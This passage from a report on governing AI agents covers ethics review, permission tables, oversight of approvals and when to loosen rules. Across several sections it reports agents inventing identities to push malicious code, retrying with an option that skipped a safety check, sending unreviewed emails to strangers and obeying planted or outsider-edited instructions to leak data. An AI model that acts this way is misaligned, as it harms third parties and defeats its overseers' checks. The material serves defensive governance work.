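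The researchers could have studied the question less intrusively. The moderators point out that OpenAI had tested AI persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum. *Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025) introduces a separate platform of the same name where researchers can study conversations between people and AI accounts. People may argue differently on a research site than on a forum they chose, so a committee would have had to weigh the loss of realism against the deception.

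### The AI Village emails

There was trouble at AI Village before the thank-you emails of December 2025. Willison quotes a November post in which the organisers describe how four AI agents sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most contained factual errors, and the agents had invented most of the addresses. No person reviewed the emails before they went out. Binksmith later conceded that the organisers should probably have told the agents to stop when they began writing to organisations.

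The December plan would have gone to the full committee. Binksmith expected the emails to waste very little time, and for any single recipient he was probably right. But finding programmers' addresses to thank them is not on the list, so low risk alone would not have spared the plan full review. The committee could have asked the organisers to find willing recipients first. After the complaints, the AI agents took a similar step by building a prototype opt-in platform, according to the project's summary quoted by the software news site It's FOSS.

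AISI's July 2026 hacking tests also needed full committee review, because the AI agents had open internet access and reduced safeguards. One agent tried to plant malicious code and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. If the approval had covered only named models, testing a new model would have required a new decision.

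### People outside the legal definitions

The AI Village organisers were studying AI agents, not Rob Pike, so he was probably not a "human subject" under the Common Rule. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain that most AI research falls outside the remit of ethics boards for this reason. An operator can cover such cases by reviewing effects on any third party. Nearly every outgoing message would then need review, which would be unworkable without the list.

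Deploying a product often falls outside the Common Rule too, because a retailer that automates complaint handling is not seeking generalisable knowledge. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* calls generative AI an extreme case of "unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". An unwanted email takes up the same amount of the recipient's time whether a scientist or a shop sends it, so the review track should depend on what the agent does, not on the operator's purpose. Enforcement is the harder problem, because managers can drop a voluntary scheme when it becomes inconvenient, whereas the Common Rule has the force of law.

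Third parties also can't consent in advance to messages they don't expect. When individual consent is impossible, *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) suggests asking a group or community, giving public notice, or seeking a waiver from an independent ethics board. US boards can waive consent for some minimal-risk studies. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady explain in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that one condition for using identifiable health data without consent is that researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise.

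An operator could similarly ask a forum's moderators for permission before an AI agent posts there. Moderators can't consent for each member, but if they refuse, the operator should normally not deploy the agent there. The r/ChangeMyView moderators say they would have refused if asked. A reviewer should not accept an expected refusal as proof that asking is impracticable.

### Daily life and shared places

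Ethics boards compare a study's risks with those of daily life, which is a poor baseline for automated messages because they are changing daily life. If people already receive 50 a day, one more looks trivial, and so will each one after it. Some readers of Retraction Watch's report defended the Zurich study by arguing that Reddit was already full of bots.

Fixed caps, like the 1998 list's limits on blood sample volume, avoid this. The reviewer can also compare the plan with sending no message. But caps go out of date, so the committee should review them at least once a year.

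A review of individual recipients would miss harm to a group or institution. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust r/ChangeMyView if they could not tell whether they were arguing with bots. Even users who never encountered one of the Zurich accounts may now distrust honest strangers. Ethics boards have little room to weigh such harm, since under the Common Rule they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) goes further, saying that boards have no authority over harm to third parties or society.

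An operator's committee can ask what would happen to a forum, charity or help desk if many operators did the same thing. It should ask this only about places the AI agent will use, because a committee that had to predict the effects on society as a whole could find a reason to block almost anything.

### Slow review and changing plans

University ethics boards often have monthly deadlines, but an AI agent can change its plan within minutes. The committee therefore has to approve limits and let the agent plan freely within them.

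*Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system whose AI agents designed psychology experiments and prepared them on a recruitment website, using only tools covered by an ethics committee's approval. After the committee approved the studies, a person launched the first one for 288 participants, and two experimenters monitored participants' messages. The system handled consent through the experiment's web page.

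The retailer's software could enforce the list in the same way, by holding any refund above the approved amount. An approved list works less well for an open-ended goal such as doing random acts of kindness, because many of the best ideas may fall outside it. The operator then has to accept delays or choose a narrower goal.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The best-documented attempt at wider review is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020. It covers risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world, while the ordinary ethics board handles risks to research participants. Researchers seeking funding from a university AI institute must complete the review before the institute releases any money.

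Applicants first write a short statement of the risks and what they will do about them. At least two panel members, one from a relevant field and one with a different perspective, then read each proposal the institute wants to fund. Each member rates their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It then clears a proposal or asks the researchers to respond. It can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

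One team was working on non-invasive ways to sense stress at work. The panel asked for specific design features to stop employers and governments from using the technology for surveillance. The researchers at first discussed only how they would protect their own data, then promised to explain the privacy features in every paper. This promise was a modest result because an employer could build a version without those features.

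In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported them all. For 26 of the small projects, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the small projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58 per cent felt the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, although 37 per cent of those who had not been asked for a response would do so only if required. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers could name a concrete change.

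These results show that researchers will tolerate review and sometimes change their plans because of it, but not that review prevents harm. The survey relied on researchers' own accounts and had no comparison group, and a few applicants had chosen the programme because of the review.

The review had grown to more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that funds the projects. Panels and researchers had identified bias as a risk in 80 per cent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. According to Stanford University (2023), several major technology companies were using the review as a model.

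Tying review to funding makes it compulsory and early. Conference reviewers see a project only when the work is finished. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that the AI conference NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021, and that organisers of another, ICLR, screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. Rejecting a paper on the Reddit experiment would have come too late to protect the people the experiment deceived. An operator could similarly tie review to access to credentials and computing power, which a team needs before it can start.

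### Proposals for AI companies

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that AI companies review new systems before their own staff use them. A deployment team would work alongside an oversight board, possibly made up of outside experts. If the board approved the deployment, it would write a policy specifying who could use the system and for what purpose. This resembles the full-committee track but covers a whole system, so the company would still need rules for individual kinds of action.

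Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets narrower conditions for outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards, such as confirming before a run that the task is solvable and stating what is out of bounds. A single reviewer could check most of these conditions.

In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object to companies judging their own tests. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to check whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They argue that the public knows about the hacking incidents of July 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is a fair point about Anthropic's incidents, which nobody had noticed at the time, but Hugging Face had announced the OpenAI attack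 before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. Outside verifiers would also judge a company's general framework, so they might never see specific plans, such as one to email a few hundred strangers.

A different proposal, *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like*, aims to protect AI systems themselves, in case they have interests that matter morally. One option is to let a model refuse a small share of experiments, perhaps 1 per cent. This would not have protected the Reddit users, and an operator who adopts it should keep it separate from the review that protects third parties.

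### Cost, delay and capture

Stanford HAI acknowledges that additional review takes time and expertise. Nearly all the researchers Bernstein and colleagues interviewed said they would not have time for a more demanding process. A small company may struggle to find even one qualified reviewer outside the team, let alone a committee, but it could share reviewers with other companies.

The benefits of ethics review are hard to weigh against these drawbacks. In a letter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, someone who wrote a book on ethics boards calls their effects "a largely data-free zone". The letter also describes a gene therapy developer who has no problem with the boards because her company has standard procedures that they accept. A published list could give operators some of that predictability. Operators could also record how long each review took, what it changed and what later went wrong,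 so that they can drop steps that achieve nothing.

Attempts to speed up review can worsen capture, in which reviewers come to serve the people they review. The think tank IFP wants federally funded researchers to be free to choose an outside ethics board, so that boards compete on speed, clarity and rigour. But researchers who need a quick answer have reason to care most about speed, and the people exposed to the risk have no say in the choice.

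Commercial boards already review much of the drug research in the United States. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, cites figures from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, showing that these boards reviewed 48 per cent of studies in 2021, up from 25 per cent in 2012. The office warned that an emphasis on speed and profit may lead some boards to pay less attention to harm.

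An internal committee faces pressure too, from colleagues who want to launch a product. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that an institution's culture can undermine a board's authority despite formal protections against retaliation. Outside members help only if managers can't simply replace them, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* cites OpenAI's former board as a warning. The operator should at least prevent teams from choosing who reviews their plans, and require any manager who overrules the committee to sign a written explanation that the outside members can publish.

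## Combining the three into one permission table, with a worked example

A permission table has a row for each kind of action, with separate entries for containment, supervision and prior review. In this invented example, a research group of 20 people wants an AI agent, which they call the assistant, to read their mail, run analysis code, book travel, pay small invoices and write to people outside the group. The office manager maintains the table.

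### One number or three entries

The simplest alternative is to give each activity a single number. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes how the software company Dayos does this for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step, then sorted the types into three tiers. In Tier 1, which covers 60 per cent of requests, the AI agent works without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample later. In Tier 2, an engineer approves each fix. Tier 3 includes production deployments and security changes, which the company leaves to people.

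Staff can remember three tiers, an auditor can quickly compare them with a log, and a manager can write "no AI agent may do Tier 3 work" into a contract. A table with three entries for each of ten activities requires 30 decisions that someone has to get right and keep up to date. If a company's requests are similar to one another, a single tier number may well be enough.

A single number doesn't show which protection an activity needs. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible and puts them in Tier 1. Staff can withdraw access to a folder, but they can't make someone forget what was in it, so the safety of a request depends on what it gives access to.

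Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) illustrates how far different measures can diverge. Anthropic had its model score nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and, separately, for autonomy. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Averaging the two scores gives 4.65 for the reminders and 3.8 for the medical records, so anyone who set permissions by that average would guard the reminders more closely.

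Four containment settings, five supervision settings and three review tracks make 60 combinations, and a four-step ladder can express only four of them. The office manager can still give each activity a label that members will remember easily, such as "goes ahead", "asks first" or "do it yourself", provided the three entries determine the label.

### Three test questions

| Factor | Test question | Entry it mainly decides |
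|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people and systems could a mistake affect before someone stops it? | Containment |
| Reversibility | If the mistake comes to light tomorrow, who can undo it, how fast and at what cost? | Supervision |
| Effects on third parties | Who else could lose time, money or privacy, and what do they get in return? | Review |

The answer on reach should be based on what the AI agent's credentials give it access to, because the agent may misjudge its own reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who typed "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. The user meant one job, but the agent's credentials also gave it access to other people's jobs.

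When a person has to check an agent's action depends on whether staff can undo it. If they can easily undo a mistake at any time, they can check afterwards. If they can undo it only for an hour, someone has to check within that hour. If nobody can undo it, a person has to approve the action first or do it themselves. The word "tomorrow" is in the question because people rarely notice a mistake immediately.

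Two actions of the same type can differ in how reversible they are. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues for taking this difference into account instead of treating the actions as equally risky. *Least Privilege and Capability Containment Designing Agents That Cannot Exceed Their Mandate*, a post on the blog notes.muthu.co, divides travel booking by reversibility into searching, holding a reservation for 15 minutes and paying.

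The third question separates the review tracks. If the answer is "nobody", and the action stays inside the group's systems and staff can undo it, the team only has to record its plan. If the answer is somebody, the full committee must review the plan, unless it is both low-risk and on the published list, in which case a single reviewer is enough.

The factors also affect one another. Restoring one wrongly renamed file takes seconds, but restoring 40,000 may take days, so greater reach can make a reversible action practically irreversible. The office manager should therefore answer all three questions before filling in any entry.

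### The research group's table

| Activity | Containment | Supervision | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the group's own papers and notes | Read-only | Unattended | Proceed and log |
| Running analysis code on copied data | Sealed | Unattended | Proceed and log |
| Cleaning the shared dataset | Rehearsal | Advice | Proceed and log |
| Summarising members' mail | Read-only | On call | Single reviewer |
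| Searching for flights and hotels | Read-only | Unattended | Single reviewer |
| Holding a seat or room for 15 minutes | Live | Unattended | Single reviewer |
| Paying for refundable travel, up to $800 | Live | Approval | Single reviewer |
| Paying known suppliers, up to $200 an invoice | Live | Watched | Single reviewer |
| Replying to outsiders who wrote first | Live | Approval | Single reviewer |
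| Writing first to an outsider | Live | Approval | Full committee |

The software refuses anything that has no row, such as signing a contract or changing the assistant's own permissions.

**Running code** has the tightest containment and the loosest supervision. A program can do whatever its machine allows, but a program on a sealed machine can't reach anything outside, so nobody needs to watch it run.

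**Cleaning the dataset** is hard to undo in practice, even though the group keeps backups. A wrong correction could go unnoticed for three months, and restoring the old version would then erase other people's work from those months. The assistant therefore edits a copy, and a group member compares the two versions and transfers the good changes. No outsider is affected, so the plan needs no reviewer.

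**Summarising mail** changes nothing, but the senders are third parties. A student may have described an illness, or a journal may have sent a confidential manuscript. A reviewer should decide which mailboxes the assistant may open. The assistant leaves anything it can't classify for the person who received it.

**Searching for flights** needs a reviewer because each search reveals to an outside website where someone may be travelling and when. The reviewer approves a list of websites once rather than approving each search.

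**Holding a room** requires live access but no supervision, because the hold lapses automatically after 15 minutes. The assistant may have only two holds at a time and may not renew them, since otherwise it could keep rooms from other customers all day.

**Paying for travel** requires approval from the traveller, who is most likely to notice a wrong date. The table has no row for non-refundable tickets, so travellers buy those themselves.

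**Paying invoices** has lighter supervision than paying for travel. The office manager reads the list of payments at four o'clock and can cancel any of them before the bank sends them at five. The supplier's account number always comes from the group's records, never from the invoice, because an outsider wrote the invoice. The assistant may pay each supplier at most $400 a week and all suppliers together at most $1,000, so the group could lose at most $1,000 in a week.

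**Outgoing mail**, whether a reply or a message to a stranger, needs approval because nobody can unsend an email. The two kinds get different review because only people who wrote to the group expect to hear from it. The committee might approve a plan to ask other researchers for the data behind their papers, with at most ten messages a week. A group of 20 would probably share a committee with neighbouring groups.

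### How small risks add up

Suppose an action harms someone once in every 10,000 times and the assistant does it 2,000 times a day, or 100 times per member. Each action has a 0.9999 chance of doing no harm. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harm in a day is

1 − 0.9999^2000 ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent.

Each action has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, but the assistant acts 60,000 times in 30 days. The chance of at least one harm in that period is 1 − 0.9999^60,000, or about 99.8 per cent, and the group should expect about six harms.

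To keep the monthly chance of harm below 5 per cent at this volume, the group would need an action that does harm less than once in 1.2 million times, or it could keep the same action and take it no more than about 17 times a day. The rows for money and mail therefore need caps as well as settings.

It is optimistic to assume that errors are independent, because an AI agent that misreads one supplier's invoice will probably misread the next one from the same supplier, and all copies of a model share its weaknesses. Suppose the harms still average six a month but come in batches of 20. The chance of any harm on a given day then falls from 18 per cent to about 1 per cent, and the chance over 30 days falls to 26 per cent. Most months would pass without harm, and the office manager might conclude that the table was working. Correlated errors therefore make a month without harm weaker evidence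 of safety, and they make daily caps more valuable because a cap limits the size of a batch.

Harmful actions seem to cluster. The 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's hacking tests came from 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 18 runs.

### The reviewer's workload

The number of requests a reviewer sees depends on how many actions the software flags. Anthropic found that a quick first filter in its coding tool's automated review flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and that a slower second check reduced this to 0.4 per cent. At 2,000 harmless actions a day, the first filter alone would send the reviewer 170 requests, and adding the second check would cut that to 8.

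How long a reviewer takes on each request depends on what they see. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused actions that an AI agent proposed. The median decision took 16.3 seconds when volunteers saw a short conventional prompt and 38.6 seconds when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps.

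| | 8.5% flagged | 0.4% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 170 | 8 |
| Time with a short prompt | 46 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time with the full log | 1 hour 49 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Dangerous actions the software fails to flag | 6.6% | 17% |

These times are rough, since a few slow decisions would raise the average above the median.

When the software flags more actions, it misses fewer dangerous ones, but the reviewer also makes mistakes. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests with the short prompt and 32.5 per cent with the full log. Suppose again that one in 10,000 of the assistant's actions is dangerous, which means it attempts one every five days. A dangerous action then gets through about every nine days if the reviewer sees 170 short prompts a day, and about every eleven days if the reviewer sees eight requests a day with a full log for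 each. The second arrangement is slightly safer and takes the reviewer five minutes a day instead of 46.

That comparison combines two unrelated experiments, and the software's miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the gap between nine and eleven days means little. The saving in time is much more certain. The volunteers also had an advantage, because half the requests they saw were unsafe. A reviewer here would see 170 flagged actions a day, with only about one in 900 dangerous, and after hundreds of harmless requests would be unlikely to examine the next one closely.

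Yan's experiment had at most 18 prompts, too few to show this effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a longer test. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every unnecessary request reduces.

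The same test shows why an operator can't multiply the error rates of two checks to get their combined error rate. Anthropic's automated review missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. Testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands overall, so if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused six. People seem to miss the same commands that the software misses, so a person who checks after the software adds less protection than the separate figures suggest.

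The reviewer's time is better spent on actions nobody can undo. In Anthropic's February study, its model classified only 0.8 per cent of tool calls as irreversible. The sample leans heavily towards programming, but at that rate 2,000 actions a day would produce 16 requests, which would take about ten minutes to review with a full log.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Suppose the assistant summarises a member's mail, and one message contains a planted instruction to collect everything about a pending grant application. The assistant copies several confidential emails into a file called "background". Later it asks permission to send the file to a researcher at another university, whom the committee has approved as a contact. The table has separate rows for reading mail and writing to outsiders, and the assistant has obeyed both.

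Hossain and colleagues tested people on cases like this. In one, a user wants to send an outside auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A planted note leads the AI agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step contains nothing suspicious.

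An AI agent can leak sensitive data even without an attacker. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate, and the report includes sensitive data. The paper recommends marking such data when the agent reads it and blocking its transfer to any unauthorised destination.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that works in a similar way. It records which files the AI agent used to make each new file, regardless of what the agent reports. When they used it to block actions, the share of attacks that succeeded against one AI agent fell from 43.3 to 5 per cent. They also used the records to give reviewers a short statement of what an action would do, such as sending raw invoice rows to the auditor. The rate of unsafe approvals was 24.2 per cent with this statement and 32.5 per cent with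 the plain log, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The statement made no difference when the violation depended on several linked steps. On this evidence, software that blocks a forbidden transfer is more reliable than a better prompt for reviewers.

Ten activities make 45 pairs, and some dangerous combinations need three. The office manager needs a quicker way to find the bad ones.

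### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one AI agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who plants text in the content can then have the data sent out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. Until developers can reliably detect planted instructions, an AI agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

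- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the AI agent should be supervised through human approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details, so it has A and B. Booking or paying would add C, so a person must confirm each booking or payment. An internal coding agent can have B and C if its developers filter out untrusted material. An agent's properties may also change during a session, for example if it loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

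Under this rule, the research group's table contains a mistake. Summarising mail is acceptable because the session has A and B but can't send anything. But a session that both searches for hotels and holds a room has all three properties, and nobody supervises it. A hotel's description could contain an instruction to reserve every available room. The cap of two holds would limit the damage, but separating the sessions is a better fix. The search session passes on only a hotel's reference number and the dates, in a fixed format, and a second session that never reads the descriptions places the hold.

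In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because his own version covered only data theft, while Meta's also covers harmful changes. But the rule addresses only the worst results of planted instructions. Meta says it does not protect against an AI agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or spam. The AI agents in AI Village, for example, sent thank-you emails without anyone tricking them into it. An assistant with only A and C could read public web pages and post nonsense on a hundred forums without breaking the rule.

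It can also be hard to tell which inputs are trustworthy. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that took instructions from a document an outsider could edit. After the outsider changed it, the agent sent unauthorised emails, removed people from a chat server and tried to shut down other agents. An operator might well have counted that document as the agent's own instructions. The research group has the same problem with any shared notes that visitors can change.

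When a task has all three properties, the rule often relies on human approval, which has weaknesses. For example, Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

The rule also depends on planted instructions remaining an unsolved problem, and newer models resist them much better. In July 2026, in a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models with automated review switched on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 per cent succeeded with a similar review and 19.03 per cent without it. Low success rates like these have been misleading before. Willison describes a 2025 study of 12 published defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. When researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. The attacks in the July test were tuned to an older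 Anthropic model, so the results don't show how the newer ones would do against an attacker who keeps adjusting. The rule is still worth applying, because separating two sessions takes little effort.

### Signs that a table is failing

| Failure | Sign | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is in the middle tier | Most rows have the same entries, and members choose "always allow" | Let the safest activities run alone and give the worst ones to people |
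| Someone splits an activity to stay under a limit | Payments bunch just below $200 | Cap the total per supplier and per week |
| People approve in seconds | Decisions come faster than anyone could read the request | Send fewer requests, each with more information |
| Nobody can justify an entry | Two people give different reasons for it | Use the stricter setting until someone writes down a reason |

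The middle tier usually gets crowded because "ask a person" seems a safe answer for any activity that people are unsure about. Users then switch off the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. The research group's table puts six of its ten activities in the single-reviewer track. That is tolerable because a reviewer approves each plan only once, but the same crowding in the supervision column would be a warning sign.

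People split activities to save time, and an AI agent may do it to finish a task. If the software refuses a $600 invoice, the assistant might try three payments of $200. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, an AI agent failed a safety check and tried again with an option that skipped the check. The office manager can check for split payments by comparing the number between $180 and $200 with the number between $160 and $180. Twelve in the first range and three in the second would call for an explanation, although the cause could be innocent, such as a supplier who charges $190 a month.

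For approvals, IMDA suggests monitoring how often people refuse or change a request and how fast they respond. Both measures can mislead. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but most prompts probably concern harmless commands, and the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see. Response time is unreliable if it includes the time a request waits in the queue. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people across 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments, while the time before a decision more than tripled. The paper attributes this to requests waiting longer and then getting less attention. The office manager should therefore time how long a request is open on the screen.

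*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends planted test requests, and points out that if approval is a formality, the AI agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. In that case, the group would have to read "approval" in its table as "unattended".

Entries that nobody can justify are hard to spot because the table looks complete. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran the same cases repeatedly through its automated reviewer. When the results for a case were inconsistent, such as six approvals and four blocks, the usual cause was a policy or prompt that was not specific enough. The office manager can run a similar test by asking several members separately whether the assistant may, for instance, reply to a journalist who wrote first. The table allows this with approval, but some members would probably say that only the head of the group should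 answer the press. If so, replies to journalists need their own row.

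## Moving an agent to a different tier

The office manager's table will go out of date. The developer may replace the model, the bank may change how it handles payments, or the group may decide after a quiet year that approvals waste time. Someone then has to decide whether to tighten a row (add barriers, supervision or review) or loosen it. These terms are clearer than "higher" and "lower" because "higher" means nearly opposite things in the biosafety and SAE schemes.

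### Lowering containment in a laboratory

Under the current NIH Guidelines, an institutional biosafety committee needs NIH's approval before it lowers containment for any project. Under the August 2026 draft, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules, NIH would still decide the initial request for a pathogen in risk group 3 or 4. The local committee would decide requests for risk group 2 pathogens and for risk group 3 and 4 pathogens that NIH had already approved for work at lower containment.

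This saves NIH from answering the same question twice, but it matches precedents by pathogen, and the right biosafety level also depends on the procedure, as it does for HIV. Unless the final policy limits each precedent to similar work, a committee might rely on an approval for small diagnostic samples when a laboratory wants to grow the same virus by the litre.

### Amendments and yearly review

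An ethics board approves a study as the protocol describes it. Under the Common Rule, researchers who want to change the study must submit an amendment and wait for approval. One experienced board member can approve a minor change, such as a reworded question, but a change to a much larger dose would need review by the full board. Researchers may make a change before the board approves it only to remove an immediate hazard to subjects. If a drug makes people faint, the team can stop giving it immediately and tell the board afterwards.

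Boards also review ongoing studies again at least once a year, a process called continuing review. The 2018 revision dropped this requirement for studies that qualify for expedited review, and for those whose only remaining work is analysing data or collecting results from routine care. The agencies behind the rule judged that yearly review of such studies took up boards' time and gave subjects little extra protection. A board can still require continuing review of these studies but must record why.

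Researchers still have to submit amendments and report unanticipated problems, so these low-risk studies now return to the board when something changes or goes wrong rather than on a set date. That works only if researchers report the event. The Zurich team that studied r/ChangeMyView, for example, changed its method without returning to its committee. An agent's operator has an advantage because software can detect a new model version or tool without anyone reporting it.

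### Software updates in cars

A manufacturer can change a driving feature overnight by sending the car new software. If an update raises the top speed of a Level 3 traffic-jam feature from 60 to 90 km/h, the feature stays at Level 3 with a wider operational design domain, because the user may still look away and must still respond to an alert. An update that lets the driver of a Level 2 feature stop watching the road moves the feature to Level 3, even if it steers no better than before.

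The SAE standard has no procedure for approving either change. In countries that apply United Nations Regulation 156, the manufacturer must check whether an update affects the vehicle's official approval and, if it does, have the approval extended. US manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator usually intervenes only after something has gone wrong.

Operators can easily overlook that an AI agent's domain has widened when its label stays the same. If a retailer raises its agent's refund limit from $50 to $500, the supervision setting in the table doesn't change, but a mistake can cost ten times as much.

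### What reopens a row

An operator can treat each row as an approved protocol, which covers only the arrangement that the reviewer saw. For the research group's assistant, these events should reopen a row:

| Event | Example | Rows to reopen | Until someone decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer retires the old model | All | Live actions need approval |
| New tool or credential | The assistant gets access to the group's calendar | Any row that could combine with it | The tool stays off |
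| New data | Personnel files move to the shared drive | Rows that can read the drive | The files stay out of reach |
| New group of people | Freelancers send invoices as well as companies | Rows that affect them | Staff handle the new group |
| Changed surroundings | The bank starts sending payments at once | Rows that relied on the old conditions | Approval |
| Incident or near miss | The assistant almost pays the wrong supplier | That row and any with the same weakness | Staff do the task |

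The bank example shows why the table needs written reasons. The assistant may pay invoices under watched supervision only because the office manager can cancel a payment between four and five o'clock. If the bank removes that hour, invoice payments need prior approval, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

A new model creates the most work, because the group must review everything again and developers release models every few months. The group can keep a fixed set of test tasks, including every task an agent has gotten wrong, and run them in the rehearsal setting before the new model does any real work. Changes that seem small, such as a reworded prompt, can go to a single reviewer, who decides after the same tests whether they are minor.

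Zeltser recommends adding a row even when a person still approves every action or the security leader is only considering more autonomy. The group then has a record of the stricter arrangement when someone asks to relax it.

### Who may tighten and who may loosen

Any member of the group, or the monitoring software, should be able to tighten a row immediately. A complaint from a supplier or a stranger should also tighten the row while the office manager looks into it. The assistant may ask for more supervision than its row requires, but the software should ignore any request it makes for less.

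Moving an agent to a less restrictive tier should require a written request, supporting evidence, and approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the change. The reviewer who approved the original plan can decide most requests. The first proposal to drop prior approval for a kind of irreversible action should go to the committee. After that, a single reviewer can apply the committee's decision to similar cases, much as local biosafety committees would under the NIH draft. The precedent should cover that kind of action and its limits, not everything a particular model does.

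If a row is needlessly strict, someone waiting for a hotel booking will complain, and the office manager can relax the row once a reviewer agrees. But nobody may notice that a row is too loose until it has caused harm. The people who ask for looser rules also tend to save themselves work, while outsiders bear part of the risk.

If tightening takes a minute and loosening takes a month, the table will get stricter after every scare until people work around it, as users do when they switch off approval prompts. The office manager should therefore confirm or reverse each emergency tightening within a week, and reviewers should answer requests to loosen by a fixed date. Tightening can also cause damage if it interrupts a half-finished job, so the software should first bring the job to its planned safe stop.

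### What a clean record proves

Suppose the members want the assistant to pay for refundable travel without prior approval, and they point to 300 payments with no harmful mistake. If every payment has the same chance *p* of doing harm, and the payments are independent, the chance of a clean record over *n* payments is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

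(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 payments without a harmful one, the bound is 1 per cent, so the true rate could still be as high as one harmful payment in every hundred.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the harm rate | Time needed at 10 a week | Time needed at 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3 weeks | 22 minutes |
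| 300 | 1% | 30 weeks | 3.6 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 6 years | 1.5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 58 years | 15 days |

An AI agent can build up a useful record on frequent actions within days, but its developer may replace the model before it has built one on rare actions. The operator has to rely on caps and rehearsal tests for those. How low the bound needs to be depends on the harm. If 1 per cent of $50 refunds were paid wrongly, the retailer would lose an average of 50 cents per refund, which it might accept. Few people would accept the same rate for leaks of confidential mail. A single harmful run raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the group would then need about 475 runs to support a bound of 1 per cent.

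The real bound is usually higher than 3/*n*. If the assistant books travel for ten people at a time and gets the dates right for all of them or for none, 300 payments count as only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 10 per cent. If staff notice only half of the harmful mistakes, the bound doubles.

If an AI agent can retake a test after failing, the operator should count the failed attempts. An agent that does harm in 1 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 clean runs in a row. If it can start again after each failure, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

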